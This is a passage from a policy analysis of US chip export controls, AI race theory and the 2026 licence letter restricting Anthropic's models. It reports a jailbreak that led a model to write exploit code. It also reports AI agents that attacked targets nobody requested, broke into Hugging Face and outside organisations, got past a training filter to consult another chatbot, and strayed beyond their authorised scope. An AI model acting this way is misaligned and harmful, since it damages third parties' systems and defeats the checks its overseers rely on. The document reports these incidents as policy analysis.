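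On security, Abiri argues that without rules, cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation will become easier in the near term, and biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, he expects governments to lose the means to keep very powerful AI under human control. Some of these dangers would come from models released by American companies, and a lead over China would not protect Americans from them.

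Other scholars doubt that "race" is the right description. Abiri lists several, including Paul Scharre in *Debunking the AI-Arms-Race Theory* (2021) and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Abiri, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the race story survives because it is useful to companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story, and because the public is ready to see competition everywhere. He also cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon on "hawkish biases", a systematic tendency to favour competitive strategies. Even critics of the race story accept that a government that believes it is in a race will act accordingly.

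None of this makes export controls a cause of deregulation. A government can restrict exports and still regulate at home, as the Biden administration did when it combined the chip rules with reporting duties for American developers. Race language has also weakened export controls. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes. Race pressure seems to work against any rule that costs American companies much, whether on safety or exports. Rules whose costs fall mostly on Chinese companies survive it more easily, which would help explain why American policy has become so lopsided.

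### China's objection

The Chinese government states its objection in terms of trade and sovereignty. On 17 November 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the new American rule on rented computing power. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) that he called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He said the United States had overstretched the concept of national security, abused export controls and interfered with normal trade and scientific cooperation between China and other countries. He also accused it of suppressing China's high-tech industries without justification and breaking understandings between the two governments.

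"Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying one country's law to conduct in another. The foreign direct product rule applies US law to foundries in Taiwan, so the description is accurate, but that doesn't settle whether the rule is legitimate.

"Economic coercion" fits less well. Coercion usually means threatening someone to change what they do, and the United States has not named anything China could do to get full access to chips. The word better suits American pressure on the foundries, since a foundry can avoid punishment by turning down the order.

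The charge of suppression is the most relevant to the race argument, and Sullivan's words lend it support, because a country can extend its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up. But Guo's objection does not depend on the American motive. He was defending China's right to trade and develop its industries, and he could object in the same terms if Washington restricted chips only to prevent unsafe training. A limit that China had helped to write would be harder to call suppression.

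### The licence letter on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export law against Anthropic, an American developer, which is hard to explain if the controls bind only rivals. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

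Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick saying it would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

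According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases. It still supported government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

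Lutnick ended the restriction in two steps:

| Date of letter | What Lutnick decided | Licence still required for |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Imposed the licence requirement | Both models, for every foreign person |
| 26 June | Exempted Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5 for other foreign persons; Fable 5 for all foreign persons |
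| 30 June | Withdrew the requirement | Neither model, though he kept the right to reimpose it |

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos in the first step. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change that list "at any time". Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, after 18 days of restrictions. Anthropic kept negotiating with the government about access to Mythos for its other partners, including foreign ones.

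#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which allows BIS to control a single company's exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two grounds he gave. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen. Reuters' legal source said the department had never used the Reform Act power before.

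Neither ground fitted the order well. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered ordinary Canadians as well as Chinese spies. It was also doubtful whether access to a model counts as an export, because someone who uses Fable online sends it questions and gets answers but never receives the model's weights. BIS had advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access is not an export, and that advice applied to software too.

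The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on large numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak, because BIS does not treat potential access to a technology as a release of it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

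#### How dangerous the jailbreak was

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that all eight of the other models it had tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If that is right, the order did little to keep this particular technique from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

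#### Whether the letter restrained a US developer

The order's terms did not limit what Anthropic could develop, and the company could still serve any American it could identify. Americans lost access because Anthropic could not readily tell which of its customers were American. A developer that already checked passports could have kept its domestic business. On this reading, the order was a rule to keep foreigners from using an American product.

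However, the order does not look much like a move in a race with China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning. A leading American company also lost sales of its best product. The order excluded foreign researchers at Anthropic too, and Rozenshtein observed that some of them might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

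Lutnick lifted the requirement on terms that went further than the order. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on standards for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also offered the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. These measures apply to American users too, so the episode restrained an American developer, though only in how it released its models.

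The effect reached other companies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Developers were not entirely free to ignore the voluntary process. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that developers now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did so, according to S&P Global (2026).

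It was still a crude system of restraint. Lutnick acted by private letter against one company, without published criteria or a right of appeal, and Kessler said that no review by other departments was required. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to comparable models. The government's motives were also open to suspicion. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When Lutnick lifted the order, he said in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

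The letter therefore shows that export law can restrict American developers too, but it strengthens the argument that the law treats Chinese companies differently. Anthropic met officials almost daily, improved a safeguard and regained its foreign customers within three weeks. A Chinese company that wants chips has no comparable way to earn access through safety work.

### Winning and restraining

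The motives behind a control do not guarantee its effects. Even if every official behind the chip controls wanted only to win, a chip that China did not receive could not train a model there, and if that model would have been dangerous, the controls prevented a danger. The Anthropic case is a smaller example. Lutnick may have wanted to protect the public, to thwart Chinese intelligence or to punish a company that had defied the Pentagon, but Fable came back with a stricter classifier in any case. Good motives do not guarantee a good result either, since a rule written for safety may block a technique that works equally well on other models.

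Motive still helps predict how long a control will last and how far it will extend. Officials who want a lead will relax a control when selling chips seems to serve that lead better, and they have little reason to accept the same limit on their own companies. Motive also affects how other governments respond. A government that believes it faces suppression will invest in substitutes and may retaliate, as China has done with its controls on rare earths.

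The controls reduce the total danger only if they prevent enough training in China to outweigh any haste they cause on either side. Advocates of a larger American lead expect less haste, because a developer that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead.

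## The case that a larger American lead makes caution possible

Some supporters of the chip controls mostly agree with critics about the motive, which is to keep the United States ahead of China. But they expect American developers to use the lead to test their models for longer. If they are right, the controls could lead to restraint even though they are part of a race.

Export controls can widen the American lead, but this argument also requires American developers to give up part of that lead for the sake of safety, which the controls cannot bring about.

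### Amodei on chips and time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view, though he did not begin with it. In January 2025 many commentators thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown that the controls were useless by training a strong model cheaply. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because when a new method halves the cost of a given ability, developers spend the same money, or more, on a better model. He guessed that the cost of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year and thought DeepSeek's model was on that trend at best.

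Amodei expected AI that was "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China did not have them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while. The United States and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help build better AI systems. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips from China, so he called them the most important factor in which world emerged. He also wanted to ban the H20, a chip Nvidia could still sell in China.

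Nothing in the 2025 essay suggests that the leader would slow down. If anything, a country that hopes to make a temporary lead permanent has a reason to hurry.

Amodei connected the controls with caution a year later, in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that denying chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully and still stay ahead. He made a similar point at Davos that month, when he criticised the Trump administration for easing the controls. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026), he thought the change left developers less time to understand the technology and its risks. They could not slow down, he said, "because we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace".

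He still made the older argument. In a letter of 27 July 2026, he wrote that China could not build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few of its own (*Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China*, 2026). His main concern in the letter was that authoritarian governments might gain permanent military superiority or repress their own citizens. An Anthropic policy paper about the two countries in 2028 describes the main task for democracies as "to avoid squandering our advantage", where squandering means helping China catch up.

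In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow how fast they improve their models. Two developments had persuaded him. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" and they used that time to make models safer.

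In the same essay, he asked the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to crack down on smuggling and on the renting of chips in data centres outside China. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he expected these steps, together with better security at AI companies, to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* highlights his wish for a lead "as large as possible", a phrase Sullivan used in 2022.

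In November, Amodei (2026) argued again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

### How much caution a lead can pay for

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead and China carries on as before. Taking six extra months to test their models would cut their lead to two months, and taking a year would put them behind.

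Kumari, drawing on reporting by Fortune, describes American companies as months ahead. On that estimate, the lead is too short to allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless China also slows down or the controls make the lead much larger. Amodei expects the controls to take three to five years to do that, but the swarm he fears could be 6 to 12 months away. Denying China a chip this winter would mostly affect models that its developers would have trained later, so any caution about the nearest danger has to rely on the lead that American companies already have.

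Using a lead to slow down is also in tension with wanting the lead to be as large as possible. The two are compatible only if the controls slow China continuously. If the controls meant that Chinese developers needed 15 months for progress that American developers could make in 12, the Americans could also take 15 months, gaining three months for safety work while the gap in ability stayed the same. This is the most favourable version of the argument, and it would explain Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But a government that wanted the largest possible lead would use the three months to get further ahead.

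### A model of leads, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a mathematical form to the idea that a leader with a margin can be careful. All three were then connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. When there are two teams and they know each other's strength, the model needs four quantities.

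- The capability lead, D, is how far the stronger team is ahead before either gives up any safety.
- The safety level, s, is a number from 0 to 1 that each team chooses for itself. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score finishes first.
- The disaster probability is 1 − s, where s is the safety level of the team that finishes first.
- Enmity, e, also runs from 0 to 1. It is the loss a team feels when its rival wins safely. At 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

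A team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it.

Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. If the follower lets it win, the leader's AI will be safe with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e). To win instead, the follower has to make up the difference in capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − D, and because it values its own safe victory at 1, that is also what it can expect. It will outbid the leader if

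s − D > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which the follower gains nothing by outbidding it:

s = D/e, or 1 if D is at least as large as e

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that when teams have full information, the probability of disaster is 1 − D/e, where D is the leader's lead and e is the enmity between the teams, or zero if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. This is also the best outcome available to the leader. If the teams choose simultaneously and ties go to the leader, the leader's safety level can be stable anywhere between D and D/e, because a leader that expects the follower to skimp on safety has to do the same.

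The following figures are invented, and serve only to illustrate the formula.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

Increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the risk from 60 to 40 per cent, which is a numerical version of Amodei's argument. But if the controls that widen the lead also raise enmity to 0.8, the risk ends up slightly higher than at the start. The risk depends on the ratio of enmity to lead, so a lead that grows by half reduces the risk only if enmity grows by less than half.

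The model also assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety, which critics doubt. The model's leader cares only about winning safely and gains nothing from a wide margin, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A real company earns more from a much better product than from a slightly better one, and a real government may want a margin for its armed forces. The formula therefore gives the most caution that a lead could support, and a real leader may choose less.

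### Whether the controls raise enmity

Chinese officials reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. This competition gives Amodei a commercial reason to want Chinese developers short of chips, but it does not make his argument wrong.

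These statements are weak evidence about e. Governments complain in public for many reasons, and enmity in the model means only how much worse a team thinks its rival's safe victory would be than its own. That difference depends largely on what each side expects the winner to do. In 2025 Amodei wrote that the United States and its allies might take "a commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage". A Chinese official who believed this would have reason to dread even a safe American victory, whether or not the United States sold China any chips.

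The same reasoning shows other ways to reduce the risk. With a lead of 0.2, lowering enmity from 0.5 to one third raises the safety level to 0.6, as would increasing the lead to 0.3. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Amodei said that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. A promise of that kind could lower enmity if China had grounds to believe it, but export controls alone do not provide them. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in the KNBA article that Beijing has an obvious question: if the United States restricts its computing power and still wants cooperation on safety, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

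Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window", a danger the formula leaves out. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. The follower in *Racing to the Precipice* can respond only by cutting its own safety, but a state can also attack the leader, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to do. A bigger lead may therefore be less safe than a moderate one, even when enmity stays the same. This is a possibility rather than a forecast, and no one has evidence of how large a lead would provoke China to act.

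### The nearest rival may be American

More than two teams are racing to build frontier models. Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams can increase the danger, and the effect of the chip controls depends on which team is second. An American developer may have a longer lead over its nearest Chinese competitor than over another American company, and export controls do not widen its lead over the American company.

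A rough extension of the two-team formula gives the leader a separate lead and a separate enmity for each rival. Suppose the leader is ahead of a Chinese team by 0.3, with enmity of 0.8, and ahead of another American company by 0.05, with enmity of 0.2. It could keep a safety level of 0.375 against the Chinese team, but only 0.25 against the American company. It has to stay at the lower level, so the risk is 75 per cent, and doubling its lead over the Chinese team would not reduce that.

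This is why the second step of Amodei's plan matters so much to his case for controls. If companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, none of them has to worry about falling behind the others, and only the lead over China matters. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Without such coordination, American companies could keep racing each other even if chip controls succeeded completely.

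### What later race models change

The sharp result D/e depends on the rule that the higher score always wins. In real development, a team that is behind may find a better method, or the leader may lose months to a failed training run. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager study races in which an advantage improves a team's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. *Racing to the Precipice* found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. In the later model, the effect of such knowledge depends on how decisive a small advantage is.

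Chance also changes how a larger lead affects the follower. With full information and no luck, the follower has no reason to gamble if cutting safety enough to win would leave it worse off than losing, but it may have a reason once luck matters. To extend the earlier payoffs, suppose the leader is careful, with a safety level of 0.9, and enmity is 0.8. A victory by the leader is then worth 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, to the follower. The follower would rather win itself at any safety level above 0.18, even at 0.2, where its victory would end in disaster four times in five. It may therefore cut its safety drastically for a small chance of winning, and the leader's caution does not prevent this.

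In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe examine when a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. They find that it depends on the technology and the competitors. A wider gap can ease the pressure on the leader and make the follower more desperate.

The effect of the chip controls then depends largely on whether a desperate follower can still reach the frontier. China's willingness to take risks does little harm if the controls prevent it from training a dangerous model at all. But if it can still train one, only by economising on everything else, safety work may be among the first things it cuts. Moderately effective controls could therefore be worse than either strict controls or none. These theoretical models cannot show which case applies, because none of them includes data from actual AI developers.

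### Whether developers have spent a lead on caution

Anthropic wrote something close to the model's logic into its own rules. In February 2026 it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles increasingly dangerous models. The earlier version included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

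Supporters of a larger lead can cite this as evidence that a lead affects a developer's decisions, because Anthropic said, in effect, that it could justify stopping only when it was ahead. But the change also removed a promise that had applied whether or not Anthropic was ahead. And a lead over China would not meet the condition if an American competitor such as OpenAI were close behind.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's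 models had broken into outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), attributed the pause to an agent that got past a filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1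 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions show that leading developers will sometimes stop while their competitors continue, but they are poor evidence that a lead was the reason. The companies attributed most of the pauses to failures that had already happened, and a company whose agents are attacking other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop them even if its rivals are close. The summer pauses also lasted weeks, while Amodei hopes for a year or more. The shelved release fits the theory better, since OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. But the stated reason was the model's behaviour, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have released it if a rival had been closer behind.

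In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He is the chief executive describing his own company, and the lead he refers to is over other companies rather than China. He also acknowledged that being ahead "accelerates the field". A company that uses its lead to set an example of careful work may also show its rivals what is possible and give them a reason to hurry.

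The US government decides how strict the chip controls are, and President Trump does not want to give up any of the American lead for the sake of caution. Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could allow China to overtake the United States, KNBA reports. Kumari quotes his view that "whoever wins AI wins". For someone who believes that, a larger lead over China does not make months of extra testing worthwhile.

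In his November essay, Amodei outlines proposed legislation on frontier AI that includes testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a requirement to pace development. Such a law would require American developers to use some of their lead for safety.

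## The case for selling chips to China

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also wants the United States to lead in AI, but he thinks refusing to sell chips to China weakens the American lead. David Sacks, as President Trump's adviser on AI, made much the same case inside the administration. They argue that Chinese developers will keep relying on American technology if they can buy American chips, and will buy from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, if they cannot. American policy moved towards their view between July 2025 and January 2026, but China then refused most of the chips on offer.

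### How sales would keep China dependent

Programmers write software for a particular maker's chips, and a company that has done so for years finds it expensive to switch. Huang wants Chinese programmers to keep writing for Nvidia's chips. According to Fortune (2025), he noted that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and called it a mistake not to have them build on American technology. Their improvements would also make Nvidia's chips more useful to other owners. Without Nvidia's chips, these researchers would improve the software for Huawei's instead.

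A ban also gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Sacks thought China wanted Huawei to grow at home and then use that position to dominate the world market, The Daily Wire reports. Huang compared the danger with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States gave up its leadership. In remarks prepared for Congress, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, he warned that Chinese companies could use a protected home market to develop rival products, set their own standards and expand abroad. He thought this had already begun by May 2026, when he said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*.

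Huang adds that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to pay for research in the United States, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ντόναλντ Τραμπ* (2025), a Greek newspaper report. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Roller Coaster for China AI Chips Takes a New Turn* reports that analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated Chinese companies could spend more than $15 billion in 2025 on chips beyond what domestic makers could supply. But Huang's argument works only if Nvidia would otherwise lack money for research, which is hard to believe of a company then worth $4 trillion.

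Huang and Sacks disagree about which chips to sell. Sacks wanted to withhold the "latest and greatest". Huang accepted export controls in principle and agreed that American companies should get the best chips first, but he told reporters in December 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips (Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025)). The policy is difficult because the chips have to be good enough to win customers from Huawei, but better chips also let those customers train better models.

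The best test of the dependence argument is what happened when sales were legal. If the argument is right, Chinese companies should buy American chips during those periods, Huawei should lose sales, and investment in Chinese substitutes should slow. Chinese chipmakers' success during a ban is weaker evidence, because a government determined to become self-sufficient would support them anyway.

Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China. He has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that, after resigning and returning to his post in late 2026, he told senators he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics".

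### From the H20 ban to the H200

The Trump administration began by tightening the controls. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a slow chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 thresholds. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports strict controls, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that the H20's fast memory still made it useful for running models on a large scale.

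Three months later the administration reversed the ban. Sacks said the sales would deprive Huawei of business and that the United States was still withholding its best chips (Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025)). In August, Trump said Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in exchange for export approvals (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025)).

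Chinese officials then raised security concerns about the H20 and told companies not to buy it. Nvidia, which had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips, stopped production, leaving thousands of finished pieces of silicon at a packaging company, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. On 17 September the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their purchases of it. Greenbot's *ByteDance, Alibaba told to ditch tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs* reports that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under the revenue-sharing deal by then.

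Nvidia hoped a better chip would satisfy both governments. Its newest generation, Blackwell, was far ahead of the H20, and Trump said in August that he would approve a version 30 to 50 per cent worse than the top model. But in November he reserved the most advanced Blackwells for American customers. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* reports that his administration never agreed to sell China any Blackwell chip, including the B30A, Nvidia's cut-down version for China.

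On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could instead sell China the H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. Officials seem to have concluded that selling it could slow China's move to its own chips while Blackwell preserved the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This reasoning was close to Sacks's version of the dependence argument.

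Many in Congress disagreed. Four days before the announcement, six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have barred officials for at least 30 months from licensing any chip more powerful than those already permitted. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, had compared selling China even a weakened Blackwell chip to giving Iran weapons-grade uranium.

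### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's decision into effect on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter that meets the rule's conditions gets a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, but BIS can still refuse the licence.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Speed | TPP below 21,000 |
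| Memory | Total bandwidth between the chip and its working memory below 6,500 gigabytes per second |
| Quantity | Exports to China and Macau of no more than half, measured in total TPP, of what US customers have received of the same product since it went on sale |
| American supply | No delay to US orders for advanced chips, and no diversion of foundry capacity that would otherwise serve US customers |
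| Forbidden users | No military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons users, whether they hold the chips or rent them remotely |
| Remote customers | A list of intended customers who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have their headquarters there |
| Trained models | If the buyer rents out the chips, no transfer of model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission |
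| Testing | An independent American laboratory checks the specifications in the United States before export, and may test a sample |

The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same peak processing speed, so its TPP is also about 15,800. AMD's published speed for the MI325X implies a TPP of about 20,900. BIS names both chips as examples, and the limit is just above the MI325X's TPP, which suggests that officials set it to fit two products they had already decided to allow, not to mark the point at which a chip becomes dangerous.

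The quantity condition allowed large sales from the start because it counts every unit that US customers have ever received. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s. That would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year, and nearly seven times the 146,000 needed for the frontier training run calculated earlier. But the limit will grow little from now on because American data centres are already retiring their H200s.

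The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States. If Nvidia sent an H200 straight from the factory in Taiwan to China, officials would still presume denial. They would also presume denial if the buyer were a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. The chips therefore have to pass through America, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff. Trump imposed it under Section 232, which lets presidents restrict imports on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff has the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule. The rule does not mention the tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a tariff on chips that stop in America on their way to China raises money in much the same way.

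### What China let its companies buy

Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks doubted that the policy would work. "They're rejecting our chips," he said in a Bloomberg interview carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). He thought China was doing so because it wanted semiconductor independence. He based this on a news article he did not identify, but later events mostly proved him right.

Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of December they had ordered more than 2 million H200s at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. These figures come from ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian account of Reuters reporting. Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and considered making them buy domestic chips too. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials approved some imports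 on condition of a "70:30" ratio with domestic chips, and warned companies against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary.

Feith told the Senate that, as of April 2026, China had not received any H200s. In July, Chinese officials said that companies could buy limited numbers for training models but should favour Chinese processors for inference (running trained models). Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips, according to reporting summarised in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By November, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while about 600,000 were stored in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

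On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H200s could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk but is only about a fifteenth of the frontier run. The chips in Hong Kong could have powered four such runs at once, so in the autumn of 2026 Chinese import policy limited this supply more than American export policy did.

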